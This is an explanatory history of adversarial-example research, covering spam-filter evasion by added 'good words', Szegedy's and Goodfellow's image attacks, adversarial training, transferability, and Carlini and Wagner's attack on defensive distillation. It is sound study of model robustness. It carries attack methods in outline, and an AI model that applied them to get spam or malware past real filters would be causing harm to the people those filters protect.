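# How adversarial examples in images and speech shaped robustness research on text

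## Basic terms, and the attacks on spam filters that came first

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it as before. The best-known examples are photographs, in which a change too faint to notice makes a neural network name the wrong object. Researchers found this effect in 2013, reproduced it in speech recognition a few years later, and carried the definitions, attacks and defences over to models that process language. The earliest attacks of this kind, however, were on text. By 2004, spammers and the researchers who studied them were getting messages past statistical filters by changing the words, without trying to hide the changes from the reader.

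### What a model computes, and from what

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Most classifiers compute a probability or score for each label and return the label with the highest. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss. The loss measures how wrong the output is. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

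Training uses how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes with each number in the input. This list of rates is the input gradient. If its entry for one pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. That increase is small, but an image has thousands of pixels, and the increases add up when the attacker nudges each one in the direction that raises the loss.

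A model receives a greyscale image as one number per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image as three numbers per pixel. Digital sound is a sequence of samples, each recording the height of the sound wave at one instant. A 16-bit sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, and speech systems commonly take in 16,000 samples for each second of audio. A change of one unit in a pixel value or a sound sample is far too small for anyone to notice.

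A sentence needs more preparation. Software first splits it into tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary. In a vocabulary of five tokens, the third becomes the one-hot vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The model then replaces this vector with an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred real numbers, such as 0.2 or −1.1, learned in training. Embeddings can vary smoothly, but nobody can type a point halfway between two tokens. The spam filters of the early 2000s used a cruder representation, which *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) describes as a bag of words, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary and no record of word order.

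### How large a change, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and a norm measures its size. For example, changing a four-pixel image from (100, 50, 200, 30) to (103, 50, 196, 30) gives a perturbation of (3, 0, −4, 0).

- The L0 norm counts the entries that changed: 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of 3² + 4²: 5.
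- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 4.

An attacker's perturbation budget limits one of these figures, and the choice of norm determines which changes are allowed. An L-infinity budget of 4 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 4. An L0 budget of 2 lets the attacker change only two pixels, but those two can go from black to white. L0 is the natural choice for text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) use it in *HotFlip*, a later attack on text classifiers, where an adversarial example with at most *r* swapped characters lies within an L0 distance of *r* from the original.

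Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, describe a grey-box case in between, in which the attacker knows what kind of model is in use but has to train a substitute on similar data. They also doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels.

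A targeted attack must produce a particular output chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Biggio and Roli prefer "error-specific" and "error-generic" because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or service. The two kinds of attack are the same for a spam filter with two labels, because the only wrong label for a spam message is the one the spammer wants.

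### A linear filter, and how to beat it

Many early spam filters were linear classifiers. They gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message, and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. The most popular kind, the naive Bayes filter, calculated the weights from word counts. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines a word's weight as the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

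Here is a filter with four words and invented frequencies.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 1% | +3.00 |
| cheap | 10% | 2% | +1.61 |
| agenda | 0.5% | 4% | −2.08 |
| thanks | 5% | 20% | −1.39 |

Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that the threshold is 2, so the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed about 7 to 1. "Cheap pills" scores 4.61, or odds of 100 to 1, and the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "agenda", which lowers the score to 2.53, still above the threshold. Adding "thanks" lowers it to 1.14, or about 3 to 1, and the message goes through. The words "cheap pills" are unchanged, and the perturbation has an L0 size of 2.

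The input gradient of this filter's score is the list of weights, so it is the same for every message. Finding the words with the most negative weights is the hard part, but a spammer who has found them once can reuse them in millions of emails.

### Finding the good words

Spammers first tried to get past filters by padding their messages with random words. *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004), a news report from January 2004, quoted an advertisement for a sexual stimulant that included the words "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle, darkorange fountain moss". Paul Graham, a programmer who had done much to popularise Bayesian filters, thought the trick was ineffective. He wrote in *So Far, So Good* that there are two ways to get past such a filter, adding good tokens or using fewer bad ones. Random words are about as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail, so they barely change the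 score.

John Graham-Cumming, the author of a filter called POPFile, tested whether adding words to spam could get it past a filter, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. He later reported in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) that adding random words to a short spam got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. In his second attack, he put a web bug in each message, a remote image whose download showed the sender that the message had arrived. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on which random words had been in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam past the filter. This was a black-box attack in which one learning system found the weaknesses of another. He judged it impractical because a mail program that blocks remote images cuts off the feedback.

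Better guesses about which words to add helped spam get past some filters. Wittel and Wu took one short spam and made 1,000 variants of it, each with 100 added words. When the words came from a dictionary, the filter SpamBayes passed none of the variants as legitimate, though it marked 978 of them "unsure". When the words came from a list of common English words, it passed 943. A second filter, CRM114, let nothing through in either test. Graham-Cumming reports one objection to the SpamBayes result, which is that the test emails carried very little header information, and real filters rely heavily on it.

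*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled the contest between spammer and filter mathematically, as a game in which each edit has a cost to the spammer and each delivered spam has a payoff. The spammer knows the filter completely, which makes this a white-box attack. In one version, a delivered spam was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words, starting with those most typical of legitimate email. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, the filter missed 408. Researchers returned to synonym replacement more than a decade later to attack neural text classifiers.

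The same paper offered a defence, an improved filter that also estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced each incoming message by editing another one. This reduced the misses to 93 when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. Biggio and Roli see the defence as a forerunner of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks against itself. However, it requires knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, they also found no stable outcome. The filter began to treat innocent words as suspicious when the spammer overused them, then treated them as innocent again after the spammer dropped them.

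Lowd and Meek called the all-knowing spammer unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn just by sending test messages. Their *Adversarial Learning* (2005) proves that for linear filters like these, which check only whether each word is present, a reasonable number of queries is enough to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In trials, the attack usually did much better, and more than half the time it came within 17% of the minimum. But it took many queries, with a median of 261,000 for successful runs against naive Bayes with a 23,000-word dictionary.

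In their companion paper on good words, Lowd and Meek looked for methods that take less effort. Their attack starts with one blocked and one delivered message and changes the delivered one word by word until the filter just barely blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time, and any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight. Lowd and Meek tried this on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A maximum entropy filter is also linear, but it sets its weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

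| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public word counts, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained them that the average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it. But an attacker who could send queries needed far fewer words to get spam past it, because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on ordinary mail therefore poorly predicted resistance to attack. Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. After training on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam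 as they had before the attack.

None of these attackers tried to make the edits invisible. A recipient may notice thirty stray words after an advertisement, but the advertisement still works if the recipient can read it and follow the link. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer can edit an email until it no longer helps to sell the product. Lowd and Meek measure cost as distance from the email that makes the best sales pitch. These messages are adversarial examples in the full sense, since any person would still call them spam. The size of the perturbation represented the spammer's expense, regardless of whether anyone noticed the edits.

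### From word weights to gradients

Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer because they have no fixed list of weights to exploit. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 detector for malicious PDF files by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. Their most aggressive attack got just 0.025% of malicious files past a non-linear version, which they credited to the non-linearity. But their attack suited linear classifiers. Against a non-linear classifier, an attacker can use the gradient, which shows which features matter most at a given input and in which direction to move them.

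Later in 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online since 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, turned this into a general method. "Test time" means that the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters only the inputs to a finished model. Let *g*(*x*) be the classifier's score for "malicious". The attack starts from a malicious input and takes a small step in the direction that lowers *g* fastest. If the result is outside the permitted distance, the attack pulls it back within that distance. It repeats this process until the score stops falling.

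They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits, each a list of 784 pixel values, with a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. They measured the budget by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (7 in the four-pixel example above), and set it at 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 per pixel. The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one.

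The main test was on PDF files, which were classified by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attack could only add keywords, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer could only add words. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Small neural networks were much harder to evade at first, because their score was nearly flat over large regions and the gradient gave no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that moved the file towards known harmless examples, which made the networks much easier to evade as well. Attacks built on a substitute model, trained on only 100 files labelled by querying the target, worked nearly as often as attacks built on the target itself. This was an early case of what researchers now call transferability.

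According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a deep image network err because they wanted to see what the network had learned, not because they had an attacker in mind. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Distance between the original and the changed input now represented how noticeable the change was to a person, rather than how much it burdened a spammer. Biggio and Roli think the smallest change that causes an error is a poor measure of security, because a real attacker who could change the input up to some limit would go all the way to that limit to make the error as certain as possible. A linear spam filter's weakness could be read from its word weights, but they trace a deep network's weakness to the features it computes, which can be far apart for two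 images that are nearly identical pixel by pixel.

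## The discovery in image classifiers, 2013 to 2014

Many computer vision methods rely on a smoothness assumption. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly, it should give the same label to every image within a small distance of it, because tiny changes do not normally change what an image shows. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that this assumption fails for deep neural networks close to almost any image, although random changes rarely reveal the failure.

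### Searching for the smallest change

Let *x* be an image with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, *r* a perturbation, and *l* a wrong label the attacker has chosen. In their white-box, targeted attack, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the *r* with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels *x* + *r* as *l* and every pixel value of *x* + *r* stays between 0 and 1.

Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

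minimise *c*·|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The first term is small when the change is small, and the second is small when the network gives *l* a high probability. The number *c* sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient and uses its recent changes to estimate how the function curves. They then searched over *c* for a small change that still produced the label *l*. The result is approximate, so an even smaller change may also produce *l*.

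The attack succeeded on every image and network they tried, including AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet photo-labelling competition by a wide margin. In the published examples, which the researchers picked at random, AlexNet labels all the altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images, measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value, was 0.006508, or about 1.7 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The researchers had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print.

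They also computed, for each of AlexNet's eight layers, an upper limit on how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because no real change has to be amplified that much. In their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) show that if a two-label classifier's score is at least *s* away from the threshold and the network amplifies changes at most *L* times, no perturbation smaller than *s*/*L* can change the label.

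### The same images fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a network's weak points are accidents of its own training, using MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained six classifiers. For each one, they altered the training images until it got all of them wrong, then showed the altered images to the other five.

Images altered to fool a network with 200 units in each hidden layer had an average distortion of 0.065, and a network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused the second network no errors, and with noise of 0.3 it misclassified 5% of images. In all 30 pairings of the six classifiers, the adversarial examples caused more errors than noise of 0.1, and in 23 they caused more than noise of 0.3. The figures for the three linear classifiers overstate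 the effect, because those classifiers already misclassified between 6.7% and 21.2% of the unaltered images.

All six networks had learned from the same images, which might have explained their shared errors. So the researchers split the 60,000 training images in half and trained three new networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different numbers of units. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the second half. The table gives the error rates on test images altered by the smallest change that fooled the original network (a distortion of about 0.06) and by the same change enlarged to 0.1.

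| Test images | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, enlarged | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C, enlarged | 27% | 50% | 100% |
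| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Few adversarial examples made with the smallest changes transferred between networks that shared no training images. When the changes were enlarged, 22% to 50% transferred, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. A minimal change only just fools the network it was made for, so it is less likely to fool another. This fits Biggio and Roli's view that a real attacker would make the largest change allowed.

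Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples, but guessed that they are spread among other inputs the way rational numbers are spread among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, although nearly every test image would have one close to it. On this view, the network's labels change in countless tiny regions, which suggests that it computes an extremely non-linear function.

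### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier like the early spam filters, whose score *w*·*x* is the sum of the inputs *x* multiplied by their weights *w*. A perturbation *η* changes the score by *w*·*η*. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most *ε*, which is an L-infinity budget. The best choice is then to raise every input with a positive weight by *ε* and lower every input with a negative weight by *ε*:

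*η* = *ε* · sign(*w*).

Every input now shifts the score in the same direction. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the total shift is *ε·m·n*, so it grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on the change to each input, *ε*, stays the same.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and *ε* is 0.007. Each input then shifts the score by 0.00007, and together they shift it by about 10.5. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, that shift can take it from 99.5% to 0.5%. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03. The two perturbations are the same size in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, but the first has nearly 400 times the effect of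 the second. Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will withstand an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although deep networks are nonlinear, their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. For example, the widely used rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

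### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around an image, its input gradient can take the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* the network's parameters, *y* the correct label, and ∇ₓ*J* the input gradient. If the gradient for four pixels is (0.5, −0.02, 3, −0.4), the method adds *ε* to the first and third pixels and subtracts it from the second and fourth. The size of each entry doesn't matter because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by the full *ε*. This method computes the gradient once per image, while L-BFGS computes it many times.

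With *ε* at 0.007, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, gave to an ImageNet picture. This corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The table gives error rates on two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. A softmax classifier is a linear classifier with one score per class. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

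| Classifier and dataset | *ε* | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An *ε* of 0.25 changes a pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this value because each MNIST pixel in effect records ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. So even in this early work, some adversarial examples were visibly different from the originals but still legible.

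The success of such a crude method supported the linear explanation, because a single straight step based on the slope at one point would often miss if the loss curved sharply near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one image along the attack direction and plotted the network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of *ε*. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, the wrong label would have come and gone. Near-linearity has limits, however, and the one-step method later failed on speech recognition.

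### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a small MNIST network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, which reduced its error on ordinary test images from 1.6% to below 1.2%. But making the adversarial examples with L-BFGS was too slow for much experimenting. The faster method made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its altered version:

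½·*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + ½·*J*(*θ*, *x* + *ε*·sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)), *y*).

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues recomputed the altered images throughout training, so the network always faced attacks on its current parameters. On MNIST, this adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. A large version of the network misclassified 1.14% of them without adversarial training and an average of 0.78% with it.

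Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. When the researchers randomly added or subtracted *ε* at each pixel during training, the network misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, and when they drew each change evenly from −*ε* to *ε*, it misclassified 90.4%. As the arithmetic above shows, random changes mostly cancel, so they rarely give the network a hard case to learn from.

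Adversarial training had clear limits. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate is for the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the network would perform against the stronger iterative attacks that followed. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that a purely linear classifier cannot learn to resist adversarial examples, because its score cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between classes.

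### Why different networks make the same mistakes

The linear explanation also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation only has to point roughly along a network's gradient and be large enough, so it will often work on another network with a similar gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and that this classifier's weights change very little when it is trained on a different sample of images.

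They tested this by giving a maxout network's adversarial examples to two simpler classifiers: a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because it is confident only near patterns it has stored. Among images that both the maxout network and the simpler classifier got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The gap supports the hypothesis, but the researchers acknowledged that the hypothesis does not explain all the shared errors.

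They also tested whether averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks would cancel out the quirks of each one. The error rate was 91.1% on adversarial examples made against all twelve together, and still 87.9% on those made against just one.

### Does the number of inputs explain it?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the linear argument. The perturbation shifts the classifier's score more as the number of inputs grows, but the original image's score grows too, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50, and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

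They also constructed two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. Following its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, at which point a person would change the label too.

The objection is sound within limits. The calculation with 150,528 inputs shows that a change aligned with the weights has far more effect than a random one, but not that it outweighs the image, whose effect depends on how strongly it also aligns with the weights. Enlarging a digit gives an attacker more pixels to change, but those pixels mostly repeat information from their neighbours, so the evidence for the right label grows too. Petersen and Zech consider the opposite case, in which the weights point in a random direction.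 When there are many inputs, the perturbation needed to change the label is then very likely to be small relative to the image.

Tanay and Griffin based their own explanation on the fact that real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary between two classes can separate these images correctly but still be tilted so that it lies close to the sheet. A short step off the sheet then crosses the boundary. They showed that, in linear classifiers, overfitting can cause this tilt and stronger penalties on large weights reduce it.

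A theorem in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) supports part of the linear account for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Daniely and Mehalel studied networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a score. They proved that a single gradient step changes the sign with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs *x* with *d* values, the step's length is about |*x*|/√*d*, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. For an image with 150,528 values, 1/√*d* is about 1/388.

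The proof resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' reasoning and is easiest to follow for a path made of many tiny steps. With high probability, the score is at most a constant *a* away from zero, and the gradient is at least *C* long. Within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3, so the network is nearly linear there and the gradient's length stays above 2*C*/3. Following the gradient for that distance therefore moves the score by at least 4*a*/3, which takes it past zero. However, the theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the standard ReLU. It shows that the architecture alone can make a network easy to fool, but a trained network's weights depend on the data.

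### Fragile features in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of the label times the feature is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature is non-robust if it helps predict the label but small perturbations can reverse its relationship to the label. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor ears or tails over a faint pattern that predicts the class equally well.

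To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as some target class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

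In a stricter version, they chose each new label by a fixed rule based on the original class, so that the visible content of each picture consistently indicated the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs, so they cannot have been just noise that happened to fool one model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

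This suggests another reason for transferability: networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from these images.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues noted. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average output. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255, 39.6% of the successful examples changed that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. When the limit was 8/255, the share was 0.2%. Crawford and colleagues call the examples that affect only one copy "adversarial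 bugs". Training on relabelled images designed not to transfer to other networks gave an accuracy of 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the same as guessing. Attacks that make very small changes thus often exploit flaws in one network, while those that make larger changes mostly exploit features that many networks share.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition, but activating one feature then partly activates others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on an artificial task for which they could compute the right answer to any altered input. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change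 that altered the output also altered the right answer. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded by exploiting the overlaps. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of the networks' features became more alike.

Stevinson and colleagues see this as refining the linear explanation. Linearity lets an attacker use the gradient, and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that it may be the main cause, though they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

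Transfer rates vary a good deal between experiments. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), changes to pixels transferred between CIFAR-10 classifiers, but changes to the networks' internal activations hardly did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between ordinary classifiers and stronger transfer between adversarially trained ones. According to *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which covers 240,000 altered images, tests that use one source network can substantially understate how vulnerable a target is.

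### The assumption about the true label

Researchers used the original labels to calculate error rates on altered photographs and digits. They assumed that a small enough change cannot alter the true label, so they did not need a person to judge each altered image. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that imperceptible changes do not "normally" change the class. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

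Petersen and Zech explicitly assume that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Their definition of an adversarial example includes an ideal classifier that always gives the true label. The altered input must lie within a set distance of the original, and the ideal classifier must give both the same label while the real classifier gives them different ones. Their existence theorem for ReLU networks also requires every input with a different true label to be further from the original than the perturbation can reach. That is safe to assume for a photograph whose pixels change by one or two grey levels, but less obvious for a digit whose pixels change by a quarter of their range, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues had to appeal to people's ability to read the altered digits.

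Researchers working on text inherited this assumption along with the definition, but text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by one grey level. The smallest edit replaces, adds or removes one token, and replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review can reverse the correct label. Limiting the number of edits therefore could not guarantee that the true label stayed the same, so researchers needed separate evidence that an altered sentence still meant the same as the original.

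## How attacking image models became a standard procedure, 2015 to 2018

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. It is quick, but it often fails when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and it does not suit an attacker who can alter only a few parts of the input. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers built attacks for these harder cases. They also found that many defences had looked strong only because their inventors had tested them with weak attacks.

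### Changing a few chosen pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, described a white-box, targeted attack that changes a small number of pixels. It relies on the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the network's outputs changes with each input. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. It gives each pixel's effect on the target class separately from its effects on the other classes.

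For a given pixel, let *a* be the rate at which the target's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and let *b* be the same rate added up over all the other classes. The pixel's saliency is

*S* = *a* · |*b*| if *a* is positive and *b* is negative, and 0 otherwise.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. For example, a pixel with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.1 fails alone, as does one with *a* = −0.5 and *b* = −6, but their sums, *a* = 4.5 and *b* = −5.9, meet both conditions and give a saliency of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, removes it from the search, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. It stops when the network returns the target label or when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels. Many later attacks on text followed the same greedy pattern, changing words instead of pixels.

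Papernot and colleagues tried 270,000 times to make a model misclassify MNIST digits, and 97.1% of the attempts succeeded. The successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

Thirty-two pixels at full brightness are easy to see, so Papernot and colleagues tested whether 349 online participants could still read the digits. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels. When it had changed more, they named 71% correctly. These results gave some support to the limit on the number of changed pixels, though even changes within the limit caused some mistakes.

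### The smallest change, and a defence that hid the gradient

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence uses the softmax function, which turns a network's raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities. Softmax can first divide every logit by a number *T*, called the temperature. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender then runs the second network at a temperature of 1.

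During training, the second network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division. Without the division, the top probability is so close to 1 that the gradient usually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An attack that follows this gradient then cannot change the input, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the logits directly. For an image *x* and a target class *t*, their L2 attack searches for the perturbation *δ* that solves

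minimise |*δ*|² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), with every pixel value between 0 and 1,

where

*f* = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of *t*, −*κ*).

If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the target has 4, *f* is 5. It falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. With *κ* at 0, raising the target's logit further doesn't lower *f*, so the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. With *κ* at 20, *f* keeps falling until the target leads by 20, which produces a larger perturbation and a more confident error. Carlini and Wagner made such high-confidence examples on an undefended network and used them to fool the distilled one by transfer.

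The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when *c* was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but it moved too quickly towards the target label and ended with a larger perturbation than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest *c* that worked, so the attack runs 20 rounds of binary search to find it.

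Two more steps keep the result a valid image. The attack writes each new pixel value as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number *w*, and then searches over *w* without restriction. At the end it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 permitted levels. If rounding undoes the attack, a search adjusts single pixels one level at a time until the label changes again.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of *f*. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used, and it produced about three times as much distortion as the best.

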